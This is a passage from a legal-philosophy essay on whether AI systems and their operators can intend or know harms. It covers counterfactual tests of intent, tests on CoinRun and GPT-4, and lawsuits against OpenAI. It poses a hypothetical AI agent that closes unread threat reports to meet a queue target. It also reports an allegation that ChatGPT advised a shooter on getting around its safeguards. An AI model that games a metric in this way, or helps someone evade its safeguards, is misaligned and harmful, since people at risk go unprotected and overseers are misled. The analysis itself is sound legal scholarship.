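Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a narrower test, under which a person acts to bring about an outcome if some other action would have served them at least as well had that outcome been certain to happen anyway.

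Let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a, meaning how good its possible results are for the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Let O be one or more features of the outcome, such as whether someone dies. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if, for O or some larger set O′ that includes it:

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed as a would have left it)

The maximum covers the alternatives a′ chosen for comparison. No smaller part of O′ may satisfy the inequality, which keeps out side effects.

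Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with Louis, who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to kill Rufus. If Sibella, but not Rufus, were going to die anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and Louis would still plant the bomb, so he does not intend to kill her.

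Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. Doing nothing is then worth 50 if it secures one death, which is still less than 80, and 100 if it secures both. Louis intends both deaths, although neither alone would explain what he did.

Under a second definition, the result an agent intends is one that is possible and that is best for the agent among the results the agent considers possible. For example, a surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the better result, so the surgeon intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies.

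Which effects count as intended can depend on the alternatives chosen for comparison. In another of the paper's examples, a philanthropist can fund five schools and four clinics, fund two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. He values each school and clinic at 1, either programme costs him 1, and he picks the first. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to help both schools and clinics. But if the second programme is also an alternative, he intends to help only the schools, because if it also guaranteed five schools, it would be worth 9 to him, more than the 8 he gets from the first.

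Whether someone intends an outcome can also depend on how finely the events are described. Suppose a person diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man, which stops it before it kills five others. The person intends the collision but not the death if "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables, but intends the death if they are a single variable. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could therefore agree on every fact and reach opposite conclusions about intent by describing the facts differently.

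The test also treats the plane passengers' deaths as unintended, because the bomber would have planted the bomb even if the passengers were going to die anyway. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds a definition of oblique intent that does not require knowing the agent's preferences.

### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

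Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a further problem with the 2018 definition. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and gets credit whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the algorithm gets even more credit. Because this is the best possible result, the definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep, although it has no influence over whether the user does.

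Ward and colleagues solve this by fixing outcomes only in particular circumstances. An agent that follows a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) intentionally causes outcome O in circumstances e if there is another policy π̂ such that:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would leave it in circumstances W]

E[U] is expected utility. The set Y must include O, the circumstances W must include e, and neither may contain anything unnecessary. By this definition, the algorithm intends a user who is awake to keep watching, because if the user were guaranteed to keep watching, it could recommend anything. It doesn't intend anything about the sleeping user, who would have left the app running no matter what it recommended.

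Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects something the agent is trying to achieve. An overseer can therefore quickly rule out direct intent when a harm could make no difference to any of the system's goals.

### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Since an agent's beliefs and goals are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also define intent by behaviour. An examiner guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to the first for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its environment changes, and changes policy only to do better.

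They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so the coin alone was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, and by this test it intended to get the coin. Both agents would have looked equally successful on the original levels.

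Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised the user to call emergency services and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation toward the word once the user had said it, but continued if the user said "apple" instead. These demonstrations did not measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

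In one test with a strange result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach this. Alternatively, they suggest, it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the extra sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In both cases, the added sentence changed something besides whether the user already knew how to make the explosive, and the same problem could affect any test that works by changing a prompt.

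The behavioural definition also covers too much. A thermostat stops heating once something else has warmed the room, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

Gervais and Nay reported AI agents persisting through failures. Such persistence is another sign of a goal, but it doesn't identify which outcome an agent is pursuing. To find out, an examiner could bring about each possible outcome in turn and see which one makes the agent stop.

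### The classifier

Under all these definitions, the messaging classifier did not intend the attack. Ashton requires an agent to choose actions, predict their results and prefer some states of the world to others. The classifier chooses among labels, using fixed weights to convert messages into a score, and does not predict the score's effects.

Someone could apply the formula Ward and colleagues use by treating the score as an action and the accuracy measure used in training as the classifier's utility. The classifier would then "intend" to be accurate, but an overseer would learn very little from that. It still couldn't intend an attack, because whether an attack happens doesn't affect that measure.

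The behavioural test is less reliable here. If an examiner arranges for the police to know about the threat, the score stays at 0.93, because the classifier's input is only the messages. If the examiner instead adds "the police already know" to the messages, the score may change, but only because the text changed.

### The manager who raises the threshold

A manager does choose among plans. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the queue from 10,089 files to 5,000 and the number of real threats in it from 90 to 75. The classifier already missed 10 threats, so the service now misses 25. Each review costs $4, and the manager counts each missed threat as a $500 loss.

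| Situation | Total cost at 0.90 | Total cost at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | $45,356 | $32,500 |
| Reviews cost $20,000 at either threshold | $25,000 | $32,500 |
| The service misses 25 threats at either threshold | $52,856 | $32,500 |

The manager prefers 0.95 to 0.90. If the review bill would be lower either way, the manager would keep 0.90, so the saving is intended. If the 25 threats would be missed either way, the manager would still choose 0.95, so the missed threats are not directly intended.

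The unread threats may still be obliquely intended, because a manager who knows these figures is almost certain that the change will leave some real threats unread. But if 1 in 200 people who write such threats carry them out, the chance that at least one of the 15 additional threats leads to an attack is about 7%, which is far from almost certain. The manager may be reckless about an attack but doesn't intend one.

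Courts have to infer the manager's purpose from other evidence because they have no table of preferences to consult. If the manager says the aim was to save money, an auditor can apply the counterfactual test by checking whether the threshold changed when reviews became cheaper or the budget grew. If it stayed at 0.95, the explanation is less convincing, though the manager may have forgotten to change it. A request to keep one user's account out of the queue, or an email about having fewer alerts to answer for, would point to a different purpose.

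Uber faced a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. It told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Streetsblog USA (2018) cites a report, based on two anonymous sources, that Uber had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. Streetsblog also reports that the company was rushing to carry paying passengers by the end of the year.

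Uber said the one-second delay was there to limit false alarms, so it would have had no reason to keep the delay if it could limit them another way. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This fits its explanation but doesn't prove it, because the company was also responding to a death and was now testing at no more than 25 mph. Nothing in this suggests that Uber wanted to hit anyone, and a death on a given test drive was far from certain, so the remaining possibilities are recklessness and negligence.

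### The agent that uses the score

Suppose the service gives an AI agent the classifier's scores and tells it to keep the queue below 100 files. The agent closes the lowest-scoring files unread, including the one that scored 0.93. The definitions of intent apply more naturally to the agent than to the classifier, because the agent has a goal and chooses how to reach it.

The agent directly intends to keep the queue short. It is harder to say whether it intends the threat to go unread, because Ashton's means-end intent covers only necessary steps, and the agent could have asked for more reviewers instead. Read literally, the definition would excuse any agent that had a harmless alternative. A better reading is that the step must be necessary to the plan the agent chose. This fits an English case Ashton cites, in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption and the court held that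 he intended to corrupt a public official.

As in the trolley problem, the result of the counterfactual test depends on how events are described. If "the file goes unread" and "the file leaves the queue" are separate events, the agent intends only the second, but if they are one event, it intends the threat to go unread. This agent removes a file by closing it unread, so treating them as one event seems more accurate, but the test does not settle that.

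An examiner can at least test which goal the agent is pursuing by running a copy of it with enough extra reviewers to keep the queue short. If the copy stops closing files, the agent was closing them to shorten the queue. If the copy continues, it may be avoiding difficult files for some other reason. The examiner should change the staffing rather than just tell the agent that it has changed, since GPT-4's refusal shows that a single sentence can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Examiners can repeat this experiment many times, which no court can do with a manager.

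Finding intent in the agent doesn't make the service guilty of anything. Someone who helps commit a crime can be liable as an accessory, but Ashton points out that this normally requires someone else to have committed the crime, and software can't commit one. The agent's intent can still be evidence about people. If a standard test would have shown that the agent was closing threats unread, its owner would find it harder to claim ignorance.

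### Recklessness in people who rely on scores

Most people who rely on a score don't want it to be wrong and aren't certain that it will be, so the more realistic charge against them is recklessness.

In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) considers a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before. Under pressure for results, the general dismisses concerns about this and lets the weapon operate independently in a city. It identifies a school as an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers.

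Whether the general is guilty of a war crime depends on which law applies. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", and the court's judges have generally required a high degree of certainty. A general who thought such a strike was possible, or even fairly likely, could escape conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, and Coco concludes that the general could be convicted under that standard.

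Repeated use makes recklessness harder to distinguish from virtual certainty. Suppose each strike has a 0.5% chance of hitting civilians by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 39% over 100 strikes and 99.3% over 1,000. A commander could therefore be only reckless about each strike but virtually certain that the campaign will kill civilians. The messaging service's manager is in the same position with the queue. A prosecutor might do better to charge the decision to use the weapon throughout the campaign than the decision to make one strike.

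Recklessness requires a risk to be substantial and unjustifiable, and that depends on more than its probability. Ashton notes that the severity of the harm also matters, so a 0.5% risk that might be acceptable for a broken window can be far too high for a death. The reason for taking the risk matters too. A manager who raises the threshold so that reviewers can find more real threats has a better justification than one who raises it to save $20,000.

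Recklessness also requires awareness, so a court has to decide what users of a system must know about it. Coco describes two positions. Under the first, users are expected to have an advanced understanding of how the system works. Under the second, that expectation is unreasonable, and all that matters is what users knew about the system's likely effects where they used it. The second position suits confidence scores better. To be reckless, a reviewer must know something like "most files with this score are harmless" or "this tool has missed threats before", but doesn't need to understand a neural network. Calibration reports, records of earlier errors and warnings from staff are therefore better evidence than the system's technical documentation.

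People who never learned of the risk aren't liable under this standard. Coco discusses negligence and strict liability (liability without fault) as ways to close that gap, though international criminal law generally doesn't punish negligence.

The Tempe findings show how the apparent type of fault can depend on awareness. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed a safety risk that it anticipated, which sounds closer to recklessness. It also found that Uber "did not adequately recognize" the risk that operators would stop paying attention, which sounds more like negligence, since nobody can consciously disregard a risk they haven't recognised. Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. These are an accident investigator's findings about safety, and a criminal court would need separate proof of what particular people at Uber knew. According to Streetsblog California,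 prosecutors did not file criminal charges against the company.

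## How courts have assigned knowledge when a machine acted

Courts have rarely had to decide who knew a fact when only software had dealt with it. Three disputes that raised this question concerned currency trades, tax refunds and email attachments. Several pending lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths also raise it, but their claims are still allegations.

### Currency trades that nobody saw

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades made by computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's program made 13 trades in which it sold about 309 Ethereum for 3,093 bitcoin. This was roughly 250 times the market price. At the market price, B2C2 would have received about 12 bitcoin.

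The trouble had begun six days earlier, when Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, and the list of orders dwindled. Two customers were trading with Ethereum they had borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software used the few remaining orders to estimate the cost of buying the Ethereum back, calculated that the customers could not afford it, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price on offer, about 10 bitcoin. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written that price into B2C2's program as a "deep price", so that the program would have a price to use even if the exchange listed no orders.

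Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew about it. Singapore's common law requires actual knowledge, which includes wilful blindness. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, accepts constructive knowledge if the party that was not mistaken also behaved unconscionably.

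Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The contracts still formed, because both sides had agreed to be bound by what their programs did, but the court had nobody whose knowledge at the moment of contract it could examine. The trial judge had contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender, whose user knows what they want it to do when they switch it on. With trading software, the judge reasoned, the knowledge that counts belongs to the programmer, who acted earlier.

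Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They emphasised that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. They therefore examined what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The later part of that period matters because a programmer, or whoever runs the program, might discover a mistake and let it keep running to profit from the mistake.

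The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had known or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept the deep price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. Two academic critics had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that has not happened. The court replied that a programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake, not its details.

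Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at the deep price, and that he had not considered how the exchange treated customers who had borrowed currency. He set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought that someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would not have reacted that way.

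Apart from its reasoning about knowledge, the majority also rejected the defence because the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of their contracts. At common law this was probably enough to defeat Quoine's defence, whatever Boonen knew.

### The dissent in Quoine

Judge Jonathan Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority's approach made the defence almost impossible to prove, because Boonen would have had to believe in advance that any trade at the deep price must result from a mistake. Any other explanation, however remote, would defeat the defence. Boonen had said that the price was meant for very unusual market conditions, but no such conditions had occurred.

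Mance asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's email showed that he had seen it too. Mance wrote that "[c]omputers are outworkers, not overlords" and that traders who use them do not agree to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

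The dissent is appealing on the facts of the case because B2C2 could have returned the bitcoin, and nobody had argued that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else. Its reasoning works less well for other kinds of harm. A court applying it to the messaging service would ask what a reasonable reviewer would have understood from the file that scored 0.93, then treat the service as if somebody had read the file. That may be a fair way to decide whether someone must return a windfall, but it is a poor basis for finding that a company had actual knowledge of a planned attack.

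Neither approach attributes a belief to the software, and none of the three criteria would have changed the result. B2C2's program used the deep price because it detected too few orders. It had no state representing that the other side was mistaken, so it did not know about the mistake on the representational or functional criterion. Its behaviour could be predicted from its rules without assuming that it had beliefs, so it did not meet the remaining criterion either.

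The functional criterion could have mattered if B2C2's program had been different. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges. Suppose its software had compared the first of the 13 trades with prices elsewhere and sent an alert of a kind that normally led staff to stop trading. B2C2 would then arguably have known something was wrong before the other 12 trades. The majority's test would give the same result only if a person had seen the alert or should have seen it.

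### Systems whose programmers did not choose the output

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Tan (2022) points out in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* that the appeal decision does not settle whose knowledge counts when a program can respond differently to the same input. Tan's main example is a neural network that keeps adjusting its weights after release, which makes its later behaviour hard for its programmers to foresee.

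Tan treats a network whose weights no longer change as deterministic. The messaging classifier is deterministic by that definition, so a court that followed *Quoine* would look at what its programmers knew. But it would learn much less from them than the *Quoine* court learned from Boonen, who chose the price of 10 bitcoin himself and could explain why. The programmers could not give a similar explanation for the attacker's account, because nobody chose its score of 0.93 or the individual weights that produced it.

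Whether a person chose the behaviour therefore seems to matter more than whether the output is repeatable. A developer can make a language model's answers far more repeatable by removing the randomness from its choice of words, but that would not help anyone predict what the model will write in a conversation that nobody has had yet.

The majority's rule about timing is easier to apply to such systems. A manager at the messaging service might learn, months after installing the classifier, that nobody was opening the flagged files. If the manager did nothing about it, a court could count that knowledge, even though the classifier's programmers had never imagined that the files would go unread.

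### Whether anyone can deceive a payment system

In fraud cases, by contrast, the organisation that used the software claims to have believed something false. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dechert, describes *SKAT v Solo Capital*, which the English High Court decided in 2025. The Danish tax authority, SKAT, tried to recover about £1.4 billion that it had paid out on 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax. Traders had sold shares just before a dividend and delivered them afterwards, which obscured who owned the shares when the dividend was paid. More than one party could then claim back tax that had been paid only once.

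To prove fraudulent misrepresentation, SKAT had to show that it had relied on false statements in the claims. An employee processed the forms, but the job did not involve considering whether the statements in them were true. The court therefore found that no human had relied on the statements.

SKAT could still have won by showing that its system had relied on the claimants' statements. English law recognises "systemic reliance", in which an organisation designs a system on the basis that the people supplying information are telling the truth. According to Dechert, SKAT produced no evidence of such a design. The system paid whenever a claimant submitted a completed form, with no meaningful check on whether the claim was valid. The court called SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and found that the weak controls, not any false statements, had caused the payments.

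This reasoning resembles the functional criterion, since it depends on how a statement affected the decision to pay. The system paid because a form was complete, regardless of whether the form was true, so it had no state that worked like a belief that the claim was valid. The representational criterion would give the same answer if the software recorded only that the form was complete. The behavioural criterion would also give that answer, because "it pays when the form is complete" predicts every payment.

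The outcome might have been different with a modest design change, such as having the software compare each claimant's stated shareholding with a bank's record and pay only when they matched. A forged bank record would then have put the software in a state that registered apparent evidence of ownership and triggered payment. A court could find that the system had relied on the record, and that the fraudster had deceived SKAT, without deciding whether software has beliefs in any deeper sense.

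The decision also creates a problem for companies that disclaim their systems' beliefs. A company that sues a fraudster for deceiving its software has to show that the software relied on certain information as true. If someone later sues the company over information the software registered, the company's earlier evidence about the software's design could help prove that the company knew that information. The company could deny this without strictly contradicting itself, because relying on a statement differs from knowing a fact, but it would have trouble arguing that its software's states count as the company's only when the company is the victim.

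The law here is not settled. SKAT obtained permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027.

### A file match that no employee checked

*United States v. Wilson* (2021) concerned the difference between a machine matching a file and a person viewing it. Google scanned files Luke Wilson had attached to emails and found that four matched images its employees had earlier identified as child sexual abuse material. Google reported the files to a national clearinghouse, which passed the report to the police. No Google employee had opened Wilson's files. An investigator opened them without a warrant, then used what he saw to obtain warrants for further searches.

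Google made the match with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, and some systems also match copies with small changes. A hash match is evidence that a file is the same as one a person has already seen, whereas the messaging classifier's score estimates how closely new messages resemble labelled examples.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search but may not go further without a warrant or some other justification. The government argued that the investigator had seen only what Google had already seen.

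The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed and overturned Wilson's conviction. Google's employees had viewed other copies of the images, but not Wilson's files. Google's report gave only a general category for the images, so the investigator learned what they showed by opening them. The court held that the match, however reliable, did not count as viewing Wilson's own files.

Other courts have decided differently. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit accepted a search based on a Google hash match because the match made it virtually certain that the files contained images Google's employees had already viewed. The Fifth Circuit had allowed police to open matched files in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), reasoning that this merely confirmed what the match indicated. A California appeals court ruled against Wilson in a separate prosecution over the same files. In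 *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police needed a warrant, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

The Sixth Circuit's reasoning is close to the functional criterion. A reliable match can serve much of the same purpose as a person viewing the file, since it identifies the file and leads Google to report it. The Ninth Circuit instead required a person to have looked at the file. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Sulyma*, when it held that a former Intel employee had no actual knowledge of information in documents he had not read.

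The functional criterion might not have changed the result in *Wilson*. A court could accept that Google knew the files were illegal and still find that the investigator went further than Google, because he learned details that were not in its report. The representational criterion supports the same result, because Google's software stored a code and a category, neither of which describes what is in a particular picture.

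These cases also limit how far a lawyer could use *Miller* against the messaging service. The Sixth Circuit relied on virtual certainty. Because real threats are so rare, a score of 0.93 on an account falls far short of that, and no employee had previously read the attacker's messages. The Fourth Amendment cases also concern only what police may open without a warrant, so a court could follow *Wilson* on searches and still hold that a company should have acted on an alert that nobody read.

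### The scores alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), their lawyers allege that the company's systems "tracked" his crisis as it developed. Paragraphs 69 to 71 contain the main figures:

- The system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.
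- Of these, 181 scored over 50% and 23 scored over 90%.
- The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The last image that he uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

More than half of the flagged messages scored 0.50 or less, so a flag did not mean the system rated self-harm content as more likely than not. A reviewer would have received 23 messages at the messaging service's threshold of 0.90, and 181 at a threshold of 0.50.

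Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag, but weaker than the same number of independent flags. A novelist writing about a suicidal character might also trigger hundreds. Reading the messages would usually show whether the user was at risk, and the rising weekly count would have been a good reason to read them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for such patterns. This allegation supports constructive knowledge because it concerns what the company could have found out.

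The complaint presents the scores as recorded live, stating that OpenAI's systems analysed every message and image in real time. But the paragraphs on the scores do not explain how the family's lawyers obtained them. The family had found the conversations on Adam's devices, and OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have run the messages through that tool after his death. The *First Amended Complaint* repeats the figures and describes them in the same way.

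What the scores prove could depend on when they were produced. Scores that OpenAI's servers produced during the conversations would show what its systems registered at the time, while scores calculated later would show only what the tool could have detected. A different version of the tool might also have given different scores. OpenAI's logs could settle this by showing when its system produced each score, which version it used, and whether the score triggered anything.

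Under the functional criterion, a high score that had no effect would not amount to knowledge. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation and that the company could send messages for human review. If OpenAI only logged the scores, they are evidence that it had information it failed to use. If the scores normally triggered a response but did not do so here, the case that OpenAI knew is stronger.

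The image that scored 0% shows why a court must also specify which part of the product it is judging. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied to the image and the messages around it, "I know what you're asking". A chatbot's claim to know something is no more reliable than its denial. But the reply also allegedly referred to Adam's earlier statements about ending his life, so an examiner using the behavioural criterion would have some reason to attribute to the chatbot a belief that he was in danger. The moderation tool's score for the same image gives no such reason. One program could have that belief without the other having it, and neither the reply nor the score establishes what anyone at OpenAI knew.

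OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in its November 2025 answer that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had told the chatbot about risk factors going back several years, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. It filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them confidential.

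OpenAI also argued that misuse, including "unforeseeable use", may have contributed to the death, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. The claim that the use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with the 100 referrals. They may help OpenAI show that it took care, but they also suggest that somebody expected users to raise suicide and built or trained the product to respond. OpenAI could have foreseen such conversations without knowing that this user would die, but negligence does not require that knowledge.

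If the court required a human at OpenAI to have been aware of Adam's messages, the scores alone would not prove actual knowledge. Under the functional criterion, the scores might prove it, depending on what they normally led to. The choice of criterion matters less for the family's negligence claims, and even less for their strict product liability claims, which do not depend on what OpenAI knew.

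No trial has tested the scores, and two procedural decisions in 2026 did not rule on them. On 30 January a judge ordered that 13 cases over ChatGPT and mental health, including *Raine*, proceed together in San Francisco (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

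### When staff allegedly read the account

The Tumbler Ridge suits differ from *Raine* because they allege that people at OpenAI assessed the danger themselves. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account, that staff reviewed it and recommended calling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI denies overruling such a recommendation.

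If the allegation is true, a court would not need a theory of machine belief. The flag would matter mainly because it led people to read the account, and a disclaimer about the classifier would be irrelevant to what they concluded. Applying any of the three criteria to the classifier would not change this.

The plaintiffs would still have to prove what the staff understood. A recommendation to call the police shows that someone thought there was a serious risk, but people also report risks they consider fairly unlikely. A court would want the reviewers' messages, the reasons they gave and any reply from the people who made the decision. If the leaders read the recommendation, they knew about the risk too. If it never reached them, the court would have to decide whether the reviewers' knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

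OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its published arguments do not depend on whether its software can know anything. It contends that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In November it also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The free-speech argument fits claims about what ChatGPT wrote better than the claim that OpenAI failed to call the police, because that claim concerns what people did with a warning.

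Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new suits around the start of September, after mediation failed. The government of British Columbia has since sued as well. On 5 December, CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered OpenAI's records of the conversations made public, over the company's objection.

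The conversations will show what a reviewer could have read, but not what anyone did read or how they interpreted it. They may also help test a claim by the magazine Mother Jones, mentioned in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. Such advice would be evidence about the product's design and testing, but not evidence that the reviewers expected an attack.

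### When the company says it could not have known

OpenAI takes a different position in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known about his plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

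"Could not have known" is a broader claim than "did not know". If no employee read the gunman's account, that might be enough to show that none had actual knowledge of the plan. To rule out constructive knowledge as well, OpenAI would need to show that a reasonable company in its position would not have discovered the plan. That depends on what the gunman wrote, whether any system flagged it, and what OpenAI normally did with such flags.

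The three criteria could produce different answers here. An examiner using the behavioural criterion might find that ChatGPT's replies make most sense if it believed the user was planning violence. A probe might find a representation of violence inside the model, but that could reflect the conversation's topic rather than a belief about the user's plans. On the functional criterion, neither finding would show that OpenAI knew unless such states in the model normally led the company to act, for example by sending the account to a reviewer.

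Even then, to defeat OpenAI's argument, the plaintiff would have to connect a finding about ChatGPT to what the company could reasonably have discovered. She could do this easily with a warning that ChatGPT produced and OpenAI's staff ignored, but not with a signal that researchers could extract only years later, using a new method. She would also have to overcome the separate argument about duty.

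### "If ChatGPT were a person"

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the same shooting after prosecutors reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The announcement cites a Florida rule under which someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as responsible as the person who commits it.

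Uthmeier judges ChatGPT by its words, as if a human had written them. His test is close to the behavioural criterion but less demanding, because it does not check whether attributing an intention to ChatGPT predicts what it does in other situations. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a helper must have had a conscious intent that the crime take place. So a shop assistant who answers a customer's questions without suspecting anything is not an accomplice, even if the customer uses the answers to commit murder.

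An examiner could test the comparison by asking the same version of ChatGPT the same questions in conversations where the user is plainly researching a novel or a school project. Unchanged replies would be evidence that ChatGPT answers such questions for anyone, not that it wanted an attack to happen. The case for attributing that intention would be much stronger if ChatGPT helped only when the user seemed to be planning violence. Ward and colleagues' proposed definition of intent would also require the examiner to show that the attack made a difference to something ChatGPT was trying to achieve.

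Even if ChatGPT passed every such test, the prosecutors would still have to connect the software's intention to OpenAI's guilt, normally through the acts and mental states of people who work there. A court could adopt something like systems intentionality and look for the company's intent in its practices, but it would then be examining how OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT, not what a person who wrote the same words would have intended.

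The prosecutors seem to recognise this. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, charts of its senior managers and a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for responding to threats and what the company had told them to do. Prosecutors would need much more to prove that anyone intended to help the gunman, because a weak reporting policy is better evidence of negligence or recklessness than of a wish that someone be killed.

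Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). A civil court can order remedies without convicting anyone of a crime, so the state does not have to show in that suit that ChatGPT would have been a murderer if it were human.

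## Laws that replace mental states with objective tests

Florida's prosecutors have to find a human intention behind ChatGPT's words because the crime they are investigating requires one. Legislators can make this unnecessary by writing laws with objective tests, which compare a person's conduct with a standard such as reasonable care, regardless of what the person knew or wanted.

### The argument for objective standards

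Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose objective tests for harm that AI causes in many areas of law. Their argument has five steps:

1. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
2. Many laws, including those on speech, copyright and crime, make liability depend on the intention of whoever caused the harm.
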